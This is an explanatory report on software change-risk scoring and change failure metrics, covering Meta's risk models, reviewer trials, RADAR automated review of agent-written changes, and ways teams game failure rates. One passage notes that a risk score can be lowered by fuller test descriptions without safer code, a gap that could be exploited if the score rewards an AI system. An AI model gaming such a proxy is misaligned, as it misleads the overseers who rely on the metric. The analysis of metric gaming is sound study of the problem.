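Suppose a company merges 90,000 routine changes and 10,000 delicate ones, and a second reviewer always halves the risk. Most routine changes have one reviewer, and most delicate ones have two.

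| | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine changes | 162 incidents in 81,000 (0.2%) | 9 in 9,000 (0.1%) |
| Delicate changes | 40 in 1,000 (4%) | 180 in 9,000 (2%) |
| All changes | 202 in 82,000 (0.25%) | 189 in 18,000 (1.05%) |

Overall, changes with two reviewers cause incidents four times as often as changes with one, even though the second reviewer halves the risk of every change, because delicate changes are more likely to get two reviewers. A model without data on which changes are delicate will therefore predict more risk when there are more reviewers. This prediction is correct, but using it as advice would be harmful, because a developer could lower the score by removing a reviewer.

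Meta's developers see the reasons for a high score, so the company would not deploy a model whose reasons seemed to favor less review or testing. Another problem was that the score kept rising during a review as more colleagues joined. Because many features were highly correlated, Meta could choose a different set that predicted about as well and whose reasons made sensible advice.

Liu and colleagues show a screen from 2026 with the opposite advice, which is to write a fuller test plan, make smaller changes and have two reviewers when a change is risky. This is probably good advice, but it comes from engineers' judgment about what makes code safer. The correlations in Meta's data cannot confirm it, and in that data having more reviewers was correlated with higher risk.

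A language model's risk score is harder to explain, because the model has no list of weights that a developer could look at. The same screen can show only that the language model "predicts high risk based on diff content". Liu and colleagues highlighted the parts of a change that most influenced the model's answer. They measured influence by the model's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it draws on each piece of the input. They tested this on changes in which experts had marked the lines that caused an outage. The two highest-ranked blocks of code made up 26% of the change and included a marked line in 53.85% of cases. The test set was probably small, since most of the published percentages are multiples of 1/26.

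Of the 55 early users who sent feedback, 48 were negative, although people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Some pointed out that the tool highlighted test files or boilerplate code. Attention weights also don't show whether code raised or lowered the risk score, so the highlighted code might be the part that led the model to rate the change as safe.

### What happened when Meta used the score

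The evidence from real use ranges from a company's own success story to a randomised trial. The weakest is Meta's 2025 announcement that developers merged more than 10,000 changes with "minimal production impact" during an important partner event in 2024, when a freeze would once have stopped them. The announcement gives no comparison group and doesn't say how many SEVs occurred. At the 2023 base rate, 10,000 average changes would cause about 17 SEVs, while 10,000 from the safer half of the ranking would cause about four.

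Mockus and colleagues describe a three-day freeze in July 2023, when Meta had record traffic. Meta used a simpler model, which scored files, to gate 26% of changes. Authors merged about a third of the gated changes after giving an accepted reason, so the freeze delayed only 17% of all changes. No major SEV occurred, but three days is too short to conclude much.

The researchers had also compared the models with the experts' lists of risky folders on past data. The lists would have gated 27.3% of changes and captured 38% of SEVs. With the same number of changes gated, the file model would have captured 56% of SEVs, and a model that scored whole changes would have captured 60.8%.

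Meta used that last model for the winter 2023 freeze, which ran at intervals from mid-November to the start of January. The model gated 16% of changes. Authors still merged some of these, amounting to 5.7% of all changes, after explaining why they could not wait. Compared with the freeze a year earlier, developers merged 42% more changes, while the number of SEVs fell by 52% and the cost of dealing with them by 47%. The number of SEVs per merged change therefore fell by about two thirds (0.48/1.42 = 0.34).

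This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed between the two winters could have contributed. Meta may have improved its tests or monitoring, or the first winter may have been unusually bad.

The model's accuracy suggests that gating was not the only cause. In the historical test, gating 27.3% of changes captured 60.8% of SEVs, so gating 16% must capture fewer. Even if it had captured 60.8%, and no author had merged a gated change, the SEV rate among the remaining changes would have been 0.392/0.84, or 47% of the rate without gating. That is a fall of 53%. Meta saw a larger fall, of two thirds, even though it was comparing with a winter that had its own freeze. Developers may have become more careful because they knew a model would score their work, which would also be a benefit of the score. The data cannot separate this effect from unrelated improvements.

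Acting on a score also affects the data used to train the next model. If a warning leads an author to fix a dangerous change, the change causes no incident and is recorded as harmless. A model that Meta later trains on those records could learn that similar changes are safe. One way to avoid both problems is to act on the score for only a random selection of changes.

Paraspatki and colleagues ran a five-week trial of what they call the Risky Diff Reviewer on 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For a random half, Meta's software assigned an extra reviewer with relevant experience. Authors who tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one saw a message requesting a reason, and could go ahead after giving one. The other half went through Meta's normal review.

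| Outcome | Difference with the extra reviewer |
|---|---|
| Final versions that fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes abandoned by their authors | +13.09% |
| Comments | +6.18% |
| Revised versions | +4.89% |
| Time from submission to merging | +0.45% |

All five differences were statistically significant. They are relative, so if 30% of changes had fallen below the threshold under normal review (an invented figure), the share with the extra reviewer would have been 32.9%, not 39.6%.

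The trial did not measure incidents. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that a lower final score is "a model output rather than an observed ground-truth risk outcome". The score depends on the test plan as well as the code, so an author might lower it by describing the tests more fully without making the code safer. This matters more if a company uses the score as a reward for an AI system.

The increase in abandoned changes also makes the main result harder to interpret. Paraspatki and colleagues define this result as the share of merged changes whose final version fell below the threshold. Abandoned changes aren't counted, so if authors abandoned some of the riskiest ones, the share could have risen without anyone improving a change. Some of the abandoned changes would have caused incidents, but at a precision of about 1%, nearly all of them were probably harmless.

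The trial could have measured incidents, but it would have reliably detected only a large effect. At the 2024 model's precision, about 70 of the roughly 8,000 changes in each group would cause a SEV if authors merged them all. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 40% in that number. Meta would have to run such a trial for many months to detect a reduction of 10 or 20%.

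Engineers in the first trial complained that the software often chose the wrong reviewer. Meta built a new recommender that gives more weight to how actively a colleague has commented on past changes and worked with the author. Paraspatki and colleagues tested it on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. The reviewers it recommended left 9.94% more comments and approved 7.77% more changes than those the old recommender chose. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold did not differ significantly between the two groups.

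## How teams lower the failure rate without reducing harm

Code authors in Meta's reviewer trial could lower a change's risk score by describing their tests more fully, without making the code any safer. A team can similarly lower its change failure rate without reducing harm, and managers give it a reason to do so when they reward a low rate or punish a high one.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops measuring well once people treat it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 article on UK monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law this more general form in 1997. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social statistics, and in 1976 he applied it to school tests. He thought test scores could be a good guide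 to achievement under normal teaching, but that once they become the goal of teaching, they stop being a good measure of what pupils know and make the teaching worse.

Failure rates can go wrong in both ways. In *Developer Productivity Metrics*, the programmer Kent Beck considers the second more serious because "people degrade the system to produce the number".

### From a measure to a target

TechBeacon, a trade publication, says more companies are setting "improve DORA metrics" as a formal objective, though it doesn't say how many. The UK Health Security Agency (2025) requires its software teams to review their DORA metrics at least every two weeks, and it rates a change failure rate below 10% as green, 10–20% as amber and anything higher as red. Its standard attaches no reward or penalty to these ratings, and warns that "chasing zero failures" can lead to over-engineering and slower delivery.

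Thresholds like these are sensitive to small differences in counting. A team that deploys every working day has ten deployments in two weeks. It is green with no failures, amber with one or two, and red with three. If one of the ten fails, an extra deployment to correct a spelling mistake would lower the rate from 10% to 9.1% and move the team from amber to green. The standard also lists only what a failure "might include", such as a bug that affects users, so teams have to judge what counts as one.

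### Seven ways to reach 5%

Suppose the online shop's managers promise a bonus for a change failure rate of 5% or lower. Last month the shop made 40 deployments of five changes each, and three of the deployments failed, a rate of 7.5%. One took the checkout offline for an hour, one made search very slow for four hours, and one hid some customers' order history for 20 minutes.

The team could change only what it records. It could also change how it works, either without harming customers or in ways that leave them worse off.

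| Move | New rate | Effect on customers | Evidence that teams do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only outages as failures | 1/40 = 2.5% | None at first | Practitioner reports; a documented case of the effect, without proof of intent |
| Don't declare the 20-minute incident | 2/40 = 5% | Possibly a slower, less organised repair | Practitioner reports; surveys on related questions |
| Switch off a feature flag and count only rollbacks and hotfixes | 2/40 = 5% | Shorter disruption | Inference |
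| Add 40 trivial deployments | 3/80 = 3.75% | Almost none | Documented padding of other counts |
| Deploy all 200 changes separately | 3/200 = 1.5% | Probably a small benefit | DORA recommends it |
| Fix forward instead of rolling back | Rollback rate falls to 0% | Often longer disruption | Inference |
| Postpone the four riskiest deployments | 1/36 = 2.8% | Needed work is late | Inference; practitioner warnings |

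### Changing only the record

DORA doesn't precisely define degraded service. *DORA change failure rate* (Koponen, 2022) points out that a team can therefore always improve its rate by adopting a laxer definition. Koponen works at Swarmia, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The practitioner blog post *DORA Metrics: Stop Ruining a Good Idea* (2022) predicts that teams will relabel incidents as "expected behavior" or "not caused by the deployment" if managers see the rate on a scorecard. Its author has watched teams argue for twenty minutes about whether something was really an incident.

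Teams can legitimately exclude some incidents from the failure rate. Koponen advises leaving out those with outside causes, such as a cloud provider's downtime. But if checkout slows just after a deployment, on a day when the payment provider is also having trouble, a team with a bonus at stake has a reason to blame the provider. A team can also lower its rate by changing what it counts as a deployment. Teams disagree in good faith about whether to count repairs, but a team that starts counting them after a bad quarter could cut its rate from 67% to 40%, using the figures in Koponen's example.

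Severity grades are just as flexible. Adaptive Capacity Labs, a consultancy that studies incidents at many companies, calls them "negotiable constructs". Some contracts give customers a refund only for incidents above a certain grade, and they tend to define the grades loosely, which gives companies a reason and some room to grade incidents lower. A manager who wants to hire more engineers may prefer a higher grade, since a serious incident can support the request. The consultancy draws these observations from its consulting work and doesn't say how often each happens.

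The number of failures counted can depend heavily on how failure is defined. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began introducing a new electronic health record system run by the contractor Oracle Health. VA OIG's *VA Needs to Strengthen Controls to Address Electronic Health Record System Major* (2024), an audit by the department's inspector general, counted 826 major incidents between October 2020 and March 2024. Only 27 involved an outage, which the contract defines as a period when the entire system is unusable. In most of the others, the system was running but some function was slow or broken.

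If the department had counted only incidents with an outage, it would have left out 97% of all incidents and 95% of the 1,909 hours of disruption. Not every incident followed a change to the system, but the auditors blamed weak control of changes for 18 of the 35 incidents they examined closely.

At a congressional hearing in November 2023, a VA official testified that the department's electronic health record system had gone 185 days without an outage. According to the hearing record, *Electronic Health Record Modernization Deep Dive* (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2024), Oracle Health had met its target for time free of other incidents in only four of the previous ten months. Only 26% of VA employees surveyed agreed that, over the past two weeks, the system had been available when they needed it and downtime had not been a problem. All three figures could be accurate, but the first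 would be very misleading on its own.

VA and its contractor, Oracle Health, also used different thresholds. VA gave an incident top priority only if both its impact and its urgency were critical, while Oracle Health's contract required only one of the two to be critical or high. From 2021, VA reported on only its top two priority levels, so two of the seven VA-caused incidents in the auditors' sample had no report.

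VA used Oracle Health's own incident reports to calculate the financial credits it was owed when the contractor missed its targets, and it had no formal procedure for checking those reports. A contractor in that position has a motive to underreport incidents, but the auditors did not accuse Oracle Health of doing so.

### Incidents that nobody declares

A team can also lower its failure rate by not declaring incidents. According to Great Circle, when managers set a target for fewer incidents, engineers go back to handling minor ones quietly, and the count falls. The company loses information about these problems, and they may also last longer when one engineer handles them alone, because declaring an incident brings in colleagues, assigns roles and keeps customer support informed. *Don't count your incidents, make your incidents count*, from a company that sells incident management software,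 likewise predicts that a low target with severe consequences will lead to "suppressing reporting" and "arguing over labels".

Neither source offers data, and there seems to be no published study of how many incidents a software company declared before and after it set such a target. In a related survey by Engprax, a software auditing firm, one in six software engineers felt unable to do things like raise concerns or admit mistakes without fear of negative consequences (BetaNews, *Software engineers feel unable to speak up about wrongdoing at work*, 2023). That fear would discourage some from declaring an incident they had caused, with or without a target.

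More is known about under-reporting in other fields. In AusIMM's *Underreporting and the implications for serious injury management*, consultants from the safety firm Sentis estimate from surveys of over 12,000 people that a quarter of incidents and near misses go unreported. According to an earlier report, staff in British anaesthesia reported only about 30% of the incidents that an independent observer would record. At the shop, a true failure rate of 7.5% would appear as 5.6% if engineers left out a quarter of their failures, and as 2.3% if they reported only 30%.

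Pressure does not always make people report less. *Witch hunts and scapegoats* (2020) surveyed 275 Australian engineers about their personal legal liability. 48% said it made them more likely to report hazards, and 5% said it made them less likely. Earlier research, mostly on operators in health care, aviation and construction, had found that blaming individuals for small failures discourages reporting. The results may differ because an engineer who reports a hazard is protected if something later goes wrong, whereas a team with a failure target only loses by reporting. If so, the Australian result is weak evidence about how bonuses for a low failure rate affect reporting.

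### Changing the work at no cost to users

When a team disables a faulty change by switching off its feature flag, there is no rollback or hotfix to count. This is also often the quickest remedy for customers, so a team that starts using flags to lower its failure rate will probably help its users too, although the rate will fall by more than the harm does.

The shop can lower its failure rate by adding trivial deployments, which do little for anyone. With three failures, it needs 300 deployments to reach a rate of 1%, so it would have to add 260 to its existing 40. Each could change something as small as a comment in the code, and a script could do this automatically. Apache DevLake counts several deployments from one pipeline run as one, which would stop the shop from padding the count within a run but not from starting 260 runs.

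Software engineers have padded other counts, though nobody seems to have documented a team padding its deployments in this way. In 2020 Hacktoberfest, a yearly event that encourages open-source contributions, offered a free T-shirt to anyone who submitted four pull requests. According to Signadot's *The wrong way to use DORA metrics*, maintainers received thousands of frivolous pull requests.

In 2026, Amazon ranked employees by how many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI language models process) they used. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relays a Financial Times report that some employees had the company's AI tool do trivial tasks to raise their totals. Amazon had told them the figures would not affect performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching anyway. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, describes similar behaviour at Meta, Microsoft and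 Salesforce. Amazon and Meta soon dropped the rankings, according to Fortune (2026). Since some employees padded a count that officially didn't affect their reviews, some engineers would presumably pad one that determined their bonus.

Rewards can also spread a practice without producing a measurable benefit. *Achievement Unlocked* (2022) studied a company that gave its developers badges for adopting DevOps practices. Deployment and testing badges led to the greatest growth in adoption. Many developers called the deployment badges a game changer, but the researchers found no improvement from these badges in the metrics they evaluated. One developer feared that vanity would lead colleagues to waste time keeping their badges.

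Splitting work into smaller deployments is much harder to judge, because DORA recommends it. Harvey advises teams to make each change as small as possible. If the shop deploys its 200 changes one at a time and the same three are faulty, its rate falls from 7.5% to 1.5%. *Stop Ruining a Good Idea* warns that engineers with a bonus at stake will split their work into "meaningless fragments", such as ten deployments, nine of which do nothing until the tenth arrives. Splitting work this way would lower the rate just as effectively.

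A manager who sees only a falling rate cannot tell whether the team made its deployments smaller or padded the count. The number of failures does not help, since it is three in both cases. Recovery time might, because engineers should find a fault faster in a deployment with one change than in one with five, whereas padding leaves the faulty deployments as large as before. But with three failures a month, it would take a long time to tell a real improvement from luck.

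### Changing the work at users' expense

Suppose a rollback would restore an online shop's checkout in five minutes, while a hotfix would take 45. If managers have set a target for the rollback rate, the engineers have a reason to choose the hotfix, which leaves checkout broken for another 40 minutes. Engineers often choose hotfixes for good reasons, so the choice alone is not evidence of gaming, and no published case shows a team making it to improve a metric.

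Shipping a hotfix instead of rolling back lowers only the rollback rate. Under Harvey's definitions, the deployment still counts as failed, and the hotfix adds to the rework rate. But a team with targets for both rollbacks and rework could meet them by leaving the fault in place until the next scheduled deployment, which is worse for customers than a rollback or a hotfix.

In the long run, postponing risky work is probably the most harmful way to lower the failure rate. Suppose four of the shop's 40 deployments replace an old payment library, and they cause two of the three failures. Postponing those four would lower the rate from 7.5% (3/40) to 2.8% (1/36). But if the old library has a security flaw, customers would remain exposed to it. The replacement may also become harder the longer the team waits.

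The VA hearing shows why this is tempting. Assistant Secretary Kurt DelBene called it a "well-established axiom" that systems become more stable when people change them less. The department had stopped introducing the record system at more hospitals to deal with its problems, and the number of incidents later began to fall. The department did this openly to protect patients, and nobody accused it of trying to improve its figures. But a team could produce a similar decline by avoiding needed work.

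cur.at's opinion piece *Perverse incentives and DORA metrics* argues that any company that tracks its change failure rate is afraid of change. This seems overstated, since a team can look at its failures without avoiding work that might cause one. The risk that teams will avoid such work comes mainly from rewarding a low rate.

### Keeping the rate from becoming a target

Following DORA's advice would prevent much of this. Harvey warns against setting the metrics as goals, relying on a single metric and competing with other teams. He also warns against comparing very different applications, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system. He recommends that developers, operations staff and release teams share all five metrics, because giving each group separate metrics leads them to blame each other.

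A company can follow this advice on paper and still have the problem, as Amazon's assurance about performance reviews shows. Employees may treat a number as a target if their managers can see it. Showing teams their own detailed figures and giving managers only a summary would be more convincing, though managers would then have less information to decide where help is needed.

Others think targets can work. DX, which sells such measurement, accepts in *Setting targets for developer productivity metrics* that a large organisation may want a goal for its change failure rate because it is simple to report. But DX says each team must then break the goal down into things it controls and set targets for those. For instance, the shop might require a canary release for every change to the checkout. Kaplan-Moss, a software engineer writing from experience, advises teams to measure for several quarters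 before setting any target, and perhaps not to set one at all.

Great Circle draws a comparison with fire departments, which set targets for how quickly they dispatch a crew and how quickly the crew leaves the station, but not for how long it takes to put out a fire, since that depends on the fire. A software company could likewise set a target for how soon an engineer responds to an alarm. Honeycomb's *Counting forest fires* similarly recommends measuring what a team can do, such as responding well, instead of counting the incidents it hopes to avoid.

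Teams can also game these targets, for example by acknowledging an alarm within a minute and then ignoring it for ten minutes. But the failure rate has no reward attached, so it can still serve as a check on whether the other efforts are working.

### How well the other safeguards work

Common safeguards for companies that do set a failure rate target are to pair the rate with other delivery metrics, have someone outside the team review incidents, or measure what users experience.

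| Move | Other delivery metrics | Outside review | Measures from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition | Little help | Works if the reviewer keeps the old definition | Work if many users are affected |
| Undeclared incidents | Little help | Works if the reviewer also checks "successful" deployments | Work if many users are affected |
| Flags switched off | No help | Works if the reviewer can see the flag history | May miss brief failures |
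| Trivial deployments | Look better too | Works | Unaffected by the padding |
| Fixing forward | Rework rate includes hotfixes | Works | Include the longer disruption |
| Postponed work | Help only if deployments become rarer | Works if the reviewer sees the list of planned work | Show harm only later |

Harvey recommends metrics with "a healthy amount of tension between them", and DX's *How to Misuse & Abuse DORA Metrics* warns against measuring deployment frequency without measuring quality. Combining metrics this way helps against a team that rushes its work, because its failure rate should rise. It is much less effective against the tactics described above. For example, trivial deployments improve both deployment frequency and the failure rate, and probably lead time too, since trivial changes get through review quickly.

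Average recovery time doesn't reliably reveal missing incidents. The shop's three failures lasted 60, 240 and 20 minutes, an average of 107. If the team doesn't declare the shortest one, the average rises to 150 minutes, which might make a manager suspicious. If the team counts only outages, the average falls to 60 minutes, so both the failure rate and recovery time improve.

The inspector general recommended that VA get incident data from Oracle Health in real time and set up a formal procedure for checking the contractor's figures. The audit also showed that an outside reviewer can find gaps in reporting from existing records. Among the sampled incidents that Oracle Health had caused, the company's reports were incomplete for 20 of 28.

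A reviewer who checks only declared incidents will miss the undeclared ones, so it is better to also check a random sample of deployments recorded as successful. Suppose a team makes 480 deployments a year, of which 36 fail, but records only 18 of the failures. The other 18 are among the 462 deployments recorded as successful. A reviewer who examines 50 of these at random has an 88% chance of picking at least one hidden failure. To recognise it, the reviewer would need records that the team can't edit, such as server logs and customer complaints.

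Review takes the reviewer's time, and it may make engineers less willing to write down what happened if they see it as a search for culprits. The reviewer must have no stake in the failure rate target, because a director whose bonus depends on the rate is a poor judge of what counts as a failure.

**Measures from users.** Padding and relabelling do not change how many customers manage to pay. The shop could track the share of checkouts that succeed, the number of complaints, or answers to a survey like the one VA employees filled in. Checkout success and surveys also reflect problems that users no longer bother to report. The chairman of the VA hearing said many employees had given up reporting faults because the help desk made it so difficult.

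Many companies turn such a measure into a service-level objective, a target for the quality of service that users receive, such as 99.9% of checkouts succeeding. Coulter's *Avoiding Goodhart's Law* warns that these objectives also fail if managers use them to punish teams. A team under pressure could exclude some kinds of failed checkout from the count, which would restart the argument over definitions.

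Measures further from the code are harder to game but provide less information about it. In DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the podcast host Viktor Farcic dismisses most technical metrics as easy to game and prefers to track, over a long period, how many prospects become customers. An engineer would struggle to fake that figure, but it also changes with prices, advertising and the season, so a team can't use it to judge whether its deployments are getting safer.

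To catch postponed work before it causes harm, the shop would have to keep a dated list of needed but risky changes, such as replacing the payment library, and ask why any of them is overdue. Surveys and sales figures will show the problem only after the harm has occurred.

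## Failure and rollback data on AI-authored changes

AI agents, which edit files, run tests and submit changes largely on their own, now write many of the changes included in failure and rollback metrics. At Meta, the number of changes per developer grew by 51% in a year, and Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of that growth to agents.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the number of production incidents caused by AI-authored changes and by human-written changes of similar difficulty. A company would need that comparison to learn whether AI-authored changes break production more often. The nearest substitutes are DORA's surveys of teams that use AI, Meta's records of changes that merged without human review, and studies of what happens to agents' code in open-source projects.

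### What DORA's surveys found

In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*. Yet respondents also reported better code and faster reviews. One explanation DORA proposed was that AI led teams to release larger batches of changes.

Larger batches alone could raise the change failure rate substantially. If each change has a 0.5% risk of causing a failure, doubling a deployment from 20 changes to 40 raises its chance of failing from 9.5% to 18.2%. If AI doubled the online shop's output and the shop kept its deployment schedule, its change failure rate would almost double, even if the AI's code were as safe as the code people wrote before.

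In DORA's 2025 data, heavier AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. DORA had changed its units, so it is hard to tell whether the link with instability had strengthened or weakened since 2024. Harvey told TechTarget that the 2025 effects are in standard deviations, which measure how widely respondents' answers vary, so they can't be compared with the 7.2% from 2024.

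DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) reprints the 2025 estimates of how AI adoption affected ten outcomes. The largest effect was on how effective individuals felt, and the second largest was on instability. All the effects were modest, at most about 0.2 standard deviations. If teams' answers were normally distributed, an effect of 0.2 would move a team from the median to about the 58th percentile.

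Respondents to the 2025 DORA survey estimated a failure rate for all their team's changes, whoever wrote them, so the survey can't show that AI-authored changes were the ones that failed. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) says that 90% of respondents used AI at work, so the estimates mostly compare heavy users with light ones. Heavy users may work on newer products, which would be less stable regardless of AI use.

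DORA regards the instability as temporary, part of a "J-curve" in which performance dips after a team adopts a new technology and later rises above its old level. That may be right, but the surveys are weak evidence for it. Each surveyed its respondents only once, and the link with instability appeared in both years.

### An assumed rise from 5% to 6%

DORA seems to have published no new survey report in autumn 2026. Its 2026 report on return on investment (ROI) contains a change failure rate that rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which is easy to mistake for a newer finding. In fact, both percentages are inputs that DORA chose for a worked example. The example estimates the yearly cost of failed deployments as

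cost = deployments × change failure rate × hours to recover × cost per hour of downtime

Before adopting AI, the imaginary company makes 50 deployments a year, and 5% of them fail. Each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour, so failures cost the company $1 million a year. After adopting AI, it makes 56 deployments a year and 6% of them fail, which costs $1.344 million. About a third of the extra $344,000 comes from deploying more often and would arise even if the failure rate stayed at 5%.

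The extra cost is small compared with the $11.6 million of yearly value that the example attributes to AI. But DORA calls the result a "high-uncertainty estimate" and invites companies to replace any number in the example with their own.

Some accounts of the DORA report mix its findings with other data. A blog post, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), presents a 242% rise in incidents per pull request as a DORA finding. The figure comes from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and lists it among its own results in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*.

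### What vendors report

Faros bases its figures on two years of automatic records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It reports that the ratio of incidents to pull requests more than tripled, rising by 242.7%. Bugs per developer rose by 54% and the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441%, while merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16.2%.

The incident ratio is difficult to interpret. It counts all incidents and all pull requests, so it can't be used to tell whether AI wrote the changes that failed. The ratio would also rise if a team started declaring small incidents that it used to fix without reporting.

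The size of the increase in incidents per pull request, 242.7%, is also puzzling. The blog post that credits DORA with the figure also says monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. If both numbers described the same teams, pull requests would have fallen by more than half (1.6/3.43 = 0.47), but Faros reports that developers merged more of them. The 242.7% may be an average of each team's own ratio, in which case a few teams with very few pull requests could raise it a great deal.

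DX, another vendor, reports in its *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* that many organisations' change failure rates moved by about three percentage points, some up and some down, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX concludes that AI amplified this volatility but did not create it. Chance alone could explain movements of that size for a single team, since 40 deployments with a true failure rate of 4% give a standard error of 3.1 points. With 4,000 deployments, the standard error would be only 0.3 points. Whether DX's figures need an explanation other than chance therefore depends on how many deployments each figure covers.

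### How RADAR approves a change

Meta has records of individual changes. As its developers and agents produced more code, colleagues reviewed a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review. Meta therefore built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets some changes merge without human review.

RADAR first sorts changes by whether they come from a codemod, the AI agent RACER, or a person. Codemods are programs that make the same kind of edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated function. They may follow fixed rules or use a language model to write each edit. RACER carries out tasks such as removing unused code, working from "runbooks", which are prompts that engineers have prepared, each for one type of task. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

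The author determines which checks apply. The table gives the usual settings, though each part of Meta can choose its own risk threshold.

| Author | Changes that qualify by risk score | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | All, once engineers approve the codemod | No |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER, trusted runbook | Safest 50% | Yes |
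| RACER, other runbook | Safest 20% | Yes |
| Person | Safest 5% | Yes |

A runbook also needs a clean safety record before its changes can merge this way. A human author must have a suitable job and belong to a team with an on-call rotation. RADAR excludes open-source code and code covered by US financial reporting rules, whoever wrote it.

Changes that pass the risk threshold go to a language model, which checks the code for signs of safety, such as edits that only add comments, tests or log messages, and for signs of danger, such as a logic error or a security hole. The model approves a change only if it finds no sign of danger and rates its confidence at least eight out of ten. Otherwise, a person reviews the change.

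An approved change from an agent or codemod merges automatically after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. Each runbook also has a daily limit, ranging from 10 to 2,000 changes. Human authors decide when to merge. A colleague still has to review the change after the first approval, but RADAR waives that review too if the change passes a stricter set of checks.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The merged changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth of the production incident rate. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that human reviewers wouldn't have caught the faults either. The paper also reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so the figure may mean that changes with human review took several times as long.

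### Why RADAR's results do not compare AI with people

These figures don't show that AI writes safer code than Meta's engineers, because RADAR also handles human-written changes, and the comparison group includes AI-authored changes that didn't qualify or that RADAR never handled. The "AI-authored" and "human-written" labels are also imprecise, since people often use AI to help write changes submitted under their own names.

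RADAR also selects changes that look safe. When Abreu and colleagues tested their best risk model on Meta's changes from 2023, 270 of the 305 changes that caused incidents were in the riskier half and 35 were in the safer half. Sorting changes by risk score alone can produce an almost eightfold difference in incident rates between two groups, even with no difference in who wrote them. RADAR adds further filters, and many of the changes it approves, such as corrected comments, could hardly cause an incident.

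Selection can even make the riskier group of changes look safer. In the following invented example, AI-authored changes are twice as likely as human-written ones to cause an incident, both inside and outside RADAR.

| | Human-written | AI-authored | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 2 incidents in 100,000 (0.002%) | 16 in 400,000 (0.004%) | 18 in 500,000 (0.0036%) |
| Ordinary review | 600 in 400,000 (0.15%) | 300 in 100,000 (0.3%) | 900 in 500,000 (0.18%) |
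| Total | 602 in 500,000 (0.12%) | 316 in 500,000 (0.063%) | 918 in 1,000,000 (0.092%) |

RADAR's incident rate is one fiftieth of the rate under ordinary review at Meta, and AI-authored changes have about half the overall incident rate of human-written ones. Both rates are lower because the AI does mostly easy work. Meta could largely correct for this by comparing human-written and AI-authored changes of the same type and similar risk score, but Adams and colleagues don't break the results down by author.

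The denominator may also make RADAR look safer. The paper gives revert and incident rates per change reviewed, but a change can't cause an incident until it merges. If the 203,570 changes that RADAR reviewed without merging never reached production, and the rates for other changes count only merged ones, then RADAR's revert rate per merged change is a little over half the rate for other changes, and its incident rate is about one thirty-first. Some of those changes probably merged after a person reviewed them, so the true figures may lie between these and the reported ones.

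Meta also relaxed a risk threshold, so that the safest 50% of changes qualified instead of the safest 25%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues say safety did not get worse, but they cite the same one third and one fiftieth figures as for the whole rollout, calculated over the same roughly 535,000 changes. These totals can't isolate the effect of the new threshold.

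Suppose RADAR had merged 500,000 changes under the old threshold, with 10 incidents, and then 50,000 under the new one, with 5 incidents. The incident rate would have risen from 2 to 10 per 100,000 changes, but the combined rate would be only 2.7. To test the new threshold, Meta would have to report incidents separately for the changes that the old threshold would have sent to a person.

### Fewer incidents for each revert

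If RADAR's revert rate was a third of the rate elsewhere and its incident rate was a fiftieth, then its number of incidents per revert was 3/50, or about one seventeenth, of the level elsewhere. This ratio doesn't depend on the choice of denominator, because both rates use the same one.

For example, suppose that engineers revert 1,500 of 100,000 ordinary changes, and that 150 of the changes cause incidents, or one incident for every ten reverts. At RADAR's relative rates, 100,000 changes would lead to 500 reverts and 3 incidents, or one incident for every 167 reverts. Someone who applied the ordinary ratio to those 500 reverts would expect 50 incidents.

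The gap has plausible explanations. If an agent deletes a function it has wrongly identified as unused, another program's tests may fail, and an engineer will revert the deletion before any user notices. Engineers may also revert an automated cleanup as a precaution, since nobody is waiting for it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that some reverts are precautionary and that engineers may repair some faults without declaring an incident. Either way, reverting a low-risk change is much weaker evidence of harm than reverting a change to the checkout.

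### Later repairs to agents' code in open source

In open-source projects, outsiders can see who submitted each change and what happened to the code afterwards. No study seems to compare how often maintainers revert agents' and people's pull requests, but *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compares how often each group's pull requests needed a later fix.

The study used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from coding agents. It covered merged pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub), including 6,774 by five agents and 5,044 by people. For each one, the researchers looked for later fixes in the same project that merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. Two researchers labelled a sample by hand to identify which fixes repaired the earlier change, and a language model judged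 the rest. When a researcher checked new samples of the model's judgments, 90% of the fixes it had accepted were correct.

Of the agents' pull requests with a full 30 days of records, 22.9% had a later fix to one of the same files, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the original change. A company that counted every later fix to the same files as a failure would have overestimated the failure rate fivefold.

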